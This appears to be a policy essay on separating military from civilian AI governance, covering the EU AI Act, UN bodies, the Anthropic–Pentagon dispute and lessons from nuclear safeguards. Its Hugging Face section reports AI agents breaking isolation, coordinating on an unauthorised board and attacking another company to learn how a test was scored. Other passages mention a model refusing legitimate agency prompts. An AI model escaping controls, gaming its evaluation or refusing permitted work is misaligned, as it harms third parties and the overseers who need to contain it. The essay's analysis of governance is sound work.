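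The AI Act does cover some military-relevant AI, namely AI that could help someone make a weapon. According to Bruun and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers of the most advanced ones to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Most major AI companies outside China had signed it by January 2026, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company must therefore consider whether its public chatbot could help a terrorist make a chemical weapon, even though the Act excludes an army's targeting software.

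The EU has also begun to mix civil and military AI in its industrial policy. In October 2025, the European Commission made defence one of 11 sectors in which it wants to speed up the use of AI, including for command and control. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of the two. The Commission now promotes military AI but has not gained any power to regulate it.

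### The division of labour at the UN

The UN has separated military from non-military AI more clearly. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed without a vote on the terms of two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bruun and colleagues report that both bodies' mandates cover only non-military AI. The panel has 40 members and writes reports on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but does not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue brings together governments and others to discuss topics such as safe systems, open-source models and the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States rejected the Dialogue and stayed away from its launch.

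The Security Council's work on AI has no such limit, because its subject is international peace and security. A United Nations outline of its September 2025 debate invited states to discuss both the responsible use of AI in general and its use by armed forces. Unlike the panel, the Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise force, so UN agencies have reason to worry if it takes up their subjects.

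Council members raised this worry at the meeting on 23 September 2026. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal says that many of them, whom she does not name, thought the Council's work should not impinge on other UN agencies that deal with AI. Other speakers were more concerned with who should regulate AI than with the Council's mandate. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to develop their own expertise and share good practice. France's foreign minister asked for an international framework, and China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms.

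Amodei argued that the Council should have a larger role. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he told its members that misuse of AI and loss of control over it were serious enough to concern them, and not only ministries of the economy or communications. Neither danger has to involve an army, so on his view the Council would also deal with some dangerous civil AI, and the division of responsibility between agencies would depend on the size of the risk.

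An article in IPS Journal argues that the division had already done harm because the Council, which could discuss only peace and security, left out AI's effects on jobs, inequality and young people's mental health. The article warns that "when everyone is in charge, no one is" and calls for one international institution with an independent technical body, an emergency mechanism and a remit that includes effects on people. But it acknowledges a practical problem with this proposal. International committees of bank supervisors work well because their members have roughly the same job at home, and few countries have a ministry for AI. A military authority would have less trouble, since almost every country has a defence ministry. That is a modest argument for separation, although defence ministries might also be the least willing to let inspectors in.

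### Dangerous uses left outside the rules

One objection to all these exclusions is that they leave the most dangerous uses of AI ungoverned. If there were no other rules, a shopping assistant would have to meet safety standards but a missile system would not. Trager and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between armies can be much fiercer than competition between companies. States that are behind may have the strongest reasons to take risks with safety.

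They reply that civil rules would also affect armies. Armed forces depend on civil technology and suppliers, so an army that buys a licensed company's model gets one that has passed civil safety tests. People may also come to expect the same standard from military systems, and regulators could later apply to those systems the methods they had tried on companies. The argument is plausible for reliability, since neither a bank nor an army wants a model that makes things up. It is less convincing for misuse. A civil test might check that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but an army may want the model because the supplier has removed that refusal.

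Another reply is that the law of war already limits whom armies may attack and by what means, whether or not they use AI. But it gives no outsider the right to test an army's model or visit its laboratory. The exclusions would do less harm if a military authority existed to do these things. The objection is therefore much stronger against the present arrangement, in which states have built parts of the civil system and almost none of the military one, than against a plan to build both.

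### The attack on Hugging Face

The other objection is that a company with no military purpose can also create serious danger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the incident report it published in August.

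An independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that, days before the Security Council met in September, a UN scientific panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents.

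No army took part, and nobody at OpenAI intended an attack, so a purely military authority would probably have had no right to investigate. Supporters of separation can reply that the incident was a matter for civil governance, and blame weak civil rules. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, OpenAI would have needed licences for the company and for its largest models, and it could have lost the company licence because of poor security. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, also suggested mainly civil remedies to the Security Council. He asked for more transparency across the industry and said the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, for instance between attackers and defenders.

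This reply works only if the civil system can act quickly. The attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI took another week to identify its own agents. The organisation Trager and colleagues propose would review a country's regulation, which is much too slow for an attack in progress. The US regulator would have had to respond, and any country whose computers the agents attacked next would have had to rely on it. A civil body could be given emergency powers to order a shutdown, but it would then have the compulsory power over commerce that supporters of separation wanted to avoid.

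The military authority's remit could instead extend to any AI that can carry out a serious cyberattack, whoever owns it. That would cover OpenAI's agents from the start of the test. But like any limit based on capability, it would also cover models with the same skills that banks and hospitals use.

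## Can military AI be told apart from civilian AI?

For a military authority and civil regulators to share the work, officials need a way to recognise military AI. They could classify AI by who uses it or by its purpose. Both tests have caused problems in practice. The problems with the purpose test are unusually well documented because the US defence department and one of its AI suppliers fought over it in court in 2026.

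### Soldiers who do police work

Limiting an authority to armed forces is not simple, even though every government knows who its soldiers are, because soldiers do different jobs in different countries. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that states have no common definition of the "military domain". Some take it to mean only defence and combat, mainly abroad. Others have their armed forces help the police, guard borders, fight organised crime or carry medicine to remote villages.

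The UN researchers sort military operations into four groups: armed conflict, other operations that use force (such as fighting pirates), support for national security (such as border control), and assistance (such as search and rescue). They acknowledge that the groups overlap. For instance, a campaign against insurgents can legally become an armed conflict once the violence is intense enough.

Suppose two neighbouring countries buy the same program for spotting people who cross a border at night. The army patrols the border in one country, and the police patrol it in the other. An authority limited to armed forces could inspect the program only in the first country, and that country could end the inspections by handing its patrols to the police.

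Diplomats have handled these differences flexibly. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes five regional consultations on military AI in 2025. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered law enforcement, border security and organised crime, to suit the region's security problems. Persi Paoli and colleagues think such variety is no obstacle to international governance. That seems right for discussions and voluntary principles, but it is harder to accept for inspections, because inspectors' right of entry would depend on how each country organises its police.

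Some weapons work happens outside the armed forces. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, belongs to the Department of Energy. In 2026 the agency told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An authority that could inspect only armed forces would have no right to ask what that work was.

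### The layers of a military system

Drafters could instead examine the AI system itself. A military system has several layers, and most of them also appear in civilian products.

| Layer | Example | Is it recognisably military? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors in a data centre | No |
| General-purpose model | Claude, Anthropic's main model | No |
| Fine-tuned model, trained further for particular users or tasks | Claude Gov, a version for national security users | Sometimes |
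| Software around the model | A contractor's program that feeds the model military data | Often, because of the data and connections |
| Weapon or decision process | A drone, or a procedure for choosing targets | Yes, if it serves combat |

Military AI is hardest to tell apart from civilian AI by its chips, although governments restrict exports of the best chips partly for military reasons. It is not much easier to tell apart by the general-purpose model it uses. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and offices use the same product to write reports.

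Claude Gov looks more promising, since Anthropic made it for national security users. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Military customers also had a looser usage policy, which allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. An inspector comparing the two versions would notice these differences.

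But civilians want the tailored version too. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to Congress and the federal courts as well as the executive branch. The commercial model had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, so Anthropic worked with the agency to allow what its staff needed. A model with fewer refusals may therefore be used by an army or by a health agency.

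At the next layer, the data users give the model is a better sign of military use than who the users are. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud service for the US government. Approved customers can use it there for work covered by American arms-export rules. In an earlier trial, one analyst at Booz Allen, a government contractor, used a Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days. A bank could run the same review with the same model, so an inspector could tell whether the work was military only from the code under review.

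The top layer is the easiest to recognise, and American law already defines part of it. A "national security system" includes an information system that serves intelligence activities, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Treaty drafters could borrow from this definition.

A system usually becomes recognisably military when someone connects a model to military data or to a weapon, often after the developer has finished its work. For example, Anthropic supplies its model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and others build it into their products.

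### Two forbidden uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began with contract terms that restricted military use of the company's AI by purpose. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. For some time they caused no trouble. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

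That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, the company's head, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can now do with information about Americans.

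The department thought a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department called the company for permission in real time. If so, the officers' objection is understandable, since they might need an answer in the middle of an attack. Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

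Neither side had a practical way to check the other. The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, read the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the department had it. An international authority would face the same difficulty if it tried to enforce a rule about what AI is used for. It would need access to the department's usage records, many of them classified, and a supplier's promise would be weak evidence of actual use.

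OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also limit the purposes its AI may be used for. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It is unclear how these prohibitions fit with Hegseth's order on lawful use. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Even if both companies adopted the same wording, an outsider would have trouble finding out whether it had any effect.

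### The ban on Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

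On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments such as defence to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the armed forces. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

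The dispute over two military and intelligence uses of Claude affected civilian agencies and businesses within weeks, largely because Anthropic supplied the same model to military and civilian customers. The Treasury, the securities regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

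Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., with a separate case for each law. The California judge stopped the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law they used concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. The law also covers only purchases for national security systems, so Hegseth had no authority under it to forbid contractors' civilian dealings with Anthropic. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

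In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues the government's case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he thinks the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that armed forces face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a fair concern about any tool that soldiers depend on, but a weaker defence of the wider ban, which also covered non-military customers.

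The Washington appeals court ruled for the department on 25 September, two to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided this law does not require a hostile motive. The majority found the department's fears reasonable because Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law requires malice.

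The majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even though the company has no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The California judge had concluded the opposite from the same events.

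Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticises this reasoning because Anthropic had already fixed the refusals, and because almost any supplier can affect its product before delivery. By the reasoning it criticises, a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying might also be a supply-chain risk. The firm's advice to contractors shows how hard it is to separate military from civil work inside a business. Contractors may have to find every direct or indirect use of Claude in their government work, and whether the restrictions extend to their general administration will depend on the case.

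Both rulings remain in force as of late 2026. The California order blocks the first designation and the wider ban, while the Washington ruling lets the department use the 2018 law to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree.

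*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were also starting to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models. Seventeen former national security officials who support Anthropic's request for a rehearing argue that other developers will hesitate to set limits on use if the Pentagon can punish them for it, according to a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, contracts are a weak way for states to set lasting limits.

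### Too late or too broad

A rule about use also takes effect only once the model exists and someone is using it or preparing to. By then, the software company in the earlier example has sold copies to banks and hospitals, and perhaps to an army that runs its copy on its own computers. An authority could order the army to stop using the model for attacks. But if the company, like Anthropic, cannot switch off the army's copy, the authority would have to rely on the army to obey.

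Replacing one model with another is also fairly quick. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Switching was surely inconvenient, but the department did not have to train a frontier model from scratch. A state that had promised not to use AI for a particular kind of attack could likewise turn to an existing commercial model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it would not need a supplier.

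If drafters gave the authority power over any AI that *could* serve a military purpose, it could act early, but its remit would cover nearly all advanced AI. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, write that people can turn many, if not most, peaceful applications of AI to harmful ends. Their study comes from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that researches arms and conflict, and draws on discussions with more than 200 experts between 2022 and 2025.

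Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three ways civilian AI could endanger peace. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a system for harm its makers did not intend. In an accident, a system does unexpected harm while people use it as intended. Structural harm comes from the spread of AI through society, for instance if false material makes people stop trusting public debate, or if freely available models change how countries compete in military technology.

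Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, when the media were not supposed to discuss it, a fake recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to be planning fraud. He denied it and lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, or firmly established that Russia made it. A remit based on potential use could still cover the software that produced the recording, along with ordinary tools for dubbing films.

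The study is better evidence of how harm could happen than of how often it will, because the experts disagreed about both likelihood and severity. But it documents what can go wrong when diplomats separate civilian from military AI. Negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out the conversion of civilian AI into weapons because military uses were outside their remit. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons and military AI concentrated on systems that armed forces develop, so they also paid little attention to civilian models that someone turns into weapons.

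Boulanin and colleagues mainly want AI developers to practice what they call responsible innovation, looking for harmful uses as they work and reducing the danger early. Small companies told the researchers that they rarely prioritize dual-use concerns and feel less able than large companies to deal with them. So the study concludes that companies cannot manage these risks alone and that governments should coordinate minimum standards. Civil regulators could do much of this, and the standards would apply to a model before any army showed interest in it.

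Drafters might be able to make the remit smaller than "all advanced AI" by testing models for dangerous cyber or biological skills, but this would keep the drawbacks of a limit by capability. They could instead adapt the rule in the chemical weapons treaty that judges a chemical by its intended purpose, which might also narrow the remit but would keep the drawbacks of a limit by purpose.

### Weapons, targets and nuclear command

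Supporters of a military authority can accept all this and still argue that some military systems and data have no real civilian equivalent. Hospitals and banks have no use for a model connected to a missile launcher, a list of enemy radar stations, or a system that carries a president's order to fire nuclear weapons. An authority could therefore leave chips and general-purpose models alone and deal only with AI that is built into weapons, trained or run on targeting data, or connected to nuclear command.

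This is a good reply because it relies on the layers where military work is easiest to recognise. The software company could keep training its model and selling it to banks without inspection. If an army's contractor connected the model to a drone's weapons, the authority could examine the drone's software and the tests showing that it could distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The American definition of a national security system suggests that lawyers could write such a remit, although it would have to be narrower than that definition to exclude general intelligence work.

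Some cases would still be hard to place. A drone that delivers medicine can use the same navigation software as one that drops bombs. A commander may ask an ordinary office model to summarise reports before ordering an air strike, with no technical link between the model and the aircraft. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that AI which speeds up military decisions could cause miscalculation and unintended escalation, and a planning tool could do this without controlling a weapon. Limiting the authority to tools that select targets or launch weapons would therefore miss some of the ways officers might make a terrible mistake, but extending it to every tool that informs a decision to use force would bring in ordinary office software, including word processors.

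The narrower remit would still cover some very serious dangers. An error in nuclear command could kill more people than almost any other failure of AI, and badly tested autonomous weapons could kill many civilians. The remit would include lethal autonomous warfare, one of the uses that Anthropic refused, but not mass surveillance, which a police force or intelligence agency can carry out without a weapon.

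It would also leave out most of the dangers that worry supporters of an international authority over advanced AI. The risks in the EU's code of practice, such as offensive hacking and loss of control, can all arise without an AI-controlled weapon, military targeting data or a link to nuclear command. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any of these. To address such dangers, states would have to rely on civil regulators or give the military-AI authority power over models that civilians use.

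## How did the control of atomic energy divide weapons work from peaceful work?

Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so the governments that tried to control atomic energy after the Second World War had to separate weapons work from civil work. In 1946, American advisers proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous part of the industry, starting with the mines. States never agreed to this, and in 1957 they created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets owners keep their mines and reactors and checks that civil material stays in civil use.

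### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants to study how an international body could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group. The group also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that developed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, began with the plan most people had in mind, in which states would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

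The consultants unanimously rejected this plan. They wrote that work on atomic power and work on atomic bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A state could legally do most of the work for a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what the state intended to do next.

The inspectors' job would also be enormous. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank, learn industrial secrets, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good scientists would want the job, which they compared to serving in the squads that enforced the American ban on alcohol. Without able scientists and research of its own, the inspectorate would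 fall behind and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

But the consultants' main objection was political. As long as states competed for uranium and built their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too. Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital, but they wanted inspectors to have much less to inspect.

### "Dangerous" and "safe" work

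Barnard and colleagues proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Inspectors would then not need to know anyone's purpose. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever the uranium is for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". They pointed out that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to show that someone is misusing a lawful one.

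This would work only because no natural material except uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only in combination with uranium, and rich deposits of both occur in few places. If people could have made atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, control would have been vastly more difficult.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also argued for limiting the Authority's remit. Its chapter on safe and dangerous activities warned that a total monopoly over atomic energy would disrupt so much of industry that states might never accept international control. The report therefore counted an activity as dangerous only if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. States and companies could carry out all other activities, mostly under licence.

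| Only the Authority | States and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

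The dangerous and safe activities depended on each other. The Authority's dangerous plants would produce the fuel for safe national reactors and generate electricity in the process. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous plant, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay in international hands. The boundary between safe and dangerous could also move as techniques improved, and the Authority would constantly re-examine it. This was sensible in a new field, but it would give the Authority a large say in how far its own monopoly extended.

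### The argument over denaturing

Most of the reactors in the right-hand column needed "denatured" fuel, which is bomb material mixed with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works in a reactor but does not readily explode. The isotopes differ in weight but behave the same way chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Barnard and colleagues thought a state that seized the fuel from one power reactor using denatured fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

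The plan relied on this claim mainly to let states run power reactors. Tracers and very small amounts of fuel would have been safe without denaturing. But without denaturing, the Authority would have had to control large power reactors too, and states would have kept little besides research and medicine.

Within weeks, scientists played down the claim. On 9 April 1946, the US State Department published a statement by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, another of the five consultants. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the state might already have a hidden plant, they thought it unwise to count on even one year. For some materials, denaturing would greatly weaken a bomb but not prevent a state from making one. They still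 expected denaturing to help as part of a wider system.

Denaturing has turned out to work much better for uranium than for plutonium, so the consultants' dividing line was reasonable for one of the two main bomb materials and wrong for the other. Uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 cannot make a practical bomb until someone enriches it again, and most nuclear power stations run on such a mixture. Plutonium from power reactors contains much plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design but does not prevent one. The US government later disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

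### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the American proposal to the UN on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the division between dangerous and safe work, though Baruch said that the public had overestimated denaturing and that the line was "not hard and fast". His main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants.

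The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto such penalties. Baruch wanted no veto for states that broke this agreement. He feared a state that seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate. The delegates applauded the speech, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

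The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to start by banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that June. Only the United States had any. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its old ones only once the system of control was working. By then, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign staff and given up its own programme.

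Historians give several reasons for the Baruch Plan's failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the failure to the start of the Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable, in which case better wording would not have saved the plan.

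In its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), the UN commission accepted that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. States disagreed mainly about who should own the plants, who should disarm first and who could punish a great power, rather than about the technical boundary between weapons work and peaceful work. Negotiators of a treaty on military AI could have the same arguments even if every engineer agreed on what counted as military.

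### How the IAEA counts material

The system that states built grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. He proposed giving countries access to nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for military purposes. The IAEA followed in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their civil nuclear material under the agency's safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection.

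The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have voluntarily let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some civil plants, but its safeguards don't cover their arsenals or the factories that supply them. The IAEA is therefore almost the reverse of an authority over military AI, because its inspectors check that civil sites don't divert material to weapons and have no power over the largest weapons programmes. An AI authority that closely followed this model would inspect companies but not the strongest armies.

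Safeguards resemble an audit. Operators measure their nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. For each part of a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because measurements contain errors. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be up to 80 kilograms. The agency therefore needs the seals and cameras as well as the arithmetic.

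The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% uranium-235 or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

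These figures are judgements, and some physicists have argued that they are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a loss, from about a month for fresh plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon.

The IAEA's standard agreement, published in 1972, largely avoids the question of purpose. Its aim is to detect in time that a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". If an inspector finds 8 kilograms of plutonium missing, the state has to explain where it went, and the inspector does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. Barnard and colleagues had wanted ownership to make purpose irrelevant, and the IAEA partly achieves this by accounting for the material.

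### Submarines and defence material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from building nuclear explosives, but it allows some military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a warship. The state must promise not to use the material in a weapon, tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, and put the material back under safeguards when it returns to civil use. The agency must agree to the arrangements but cannot demand classified information about the military work.

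No state had used this exception when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines under their AUKUS partnership. British and American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, so each reactor would hold many times the significant quantity in a vessel designed to be hard to find. The three governments said that Australia would receive the reactors sealed and would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. China and other critics worried that the precedent could let a state seeking nuclear weapons use a submarine programme as cover for removing bomb material from inspection.

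In Western Europe, Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has run its own inspections since the late 1950s to check that operators use nuclear material as they have declared. Article 84 of its founding treaty explicitly bars inspectors from material for defence needs while it is being specially processed for that purpose, and afterwards once it is in a military establishment. Uranium that a government hopes to use for defence therefore remains under inspection until this processing begins. France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, was the only founding member that came to need the exclusion for weapons.

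A similar clause would be much harder to apply to AI. When uranium enters a weapons workshop, it leaves the civil stock, and the accounts show the change. But the software company in the earlier example could give an army a copy of its model while banks kept using the original. A state could also declare a whole data centre military and withdraw it from inspection, as it can withdraw submarine fuel. That exception would remove most of the work of a body meant to control military AI.

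### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, and found the declared material where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had also been trying to enrich uranium in secret, mainly with large electromagnets. The Americans had used this method during the Second World War, and most experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to revive. Some of the secret research had taken place in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had not routinely been allowed to enter.

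The accounting had worked for the material Iraq declared, but it could not detect what Iraq had left out. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and research on nuclear fuel even when no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that would show whether someone had enriched uranium there. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

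The agency still has no power over nuclear arsenals, but to find hidden weapons work it now looks at much more of civil industry, including machine shops and laboratories that contain no uranium. An AI authority worried about secret data centres would probably come under the same pressure. It might start with declared chips and soon want records from chip factories, electricity suppliers and research groups.

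### Why uranium allowed a line

Several features of nuclear material made these arrangements possible. It is fairly scarce in concentrated form, inspectors can weigh and measure it, and nobody can copy it. A uranium bomb also needs uranium enriched far beyond what most civil users need, and instruments can detect the difference. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power stations contains 3% to 5%, and the uranium in a typical weapon contains about 90%.

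The 20% enrichment boundary does not fully separate civil work from weapons work. The same centrifuges can make power-station fuel and bomb material, and enriching uranium to 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. A state can therefore do most of the enrichment for a bomb in a lawful civil plant, as Barnard and colleagues had feared. The boundary is still useful because inspectors can measure enrichment, and a state that exceeds 20% usually has to explain why.

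Alliances and threats, as well as measurement and inspections, limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, notes that South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb anyway. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them within a decade.

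### Are chips like uranium?

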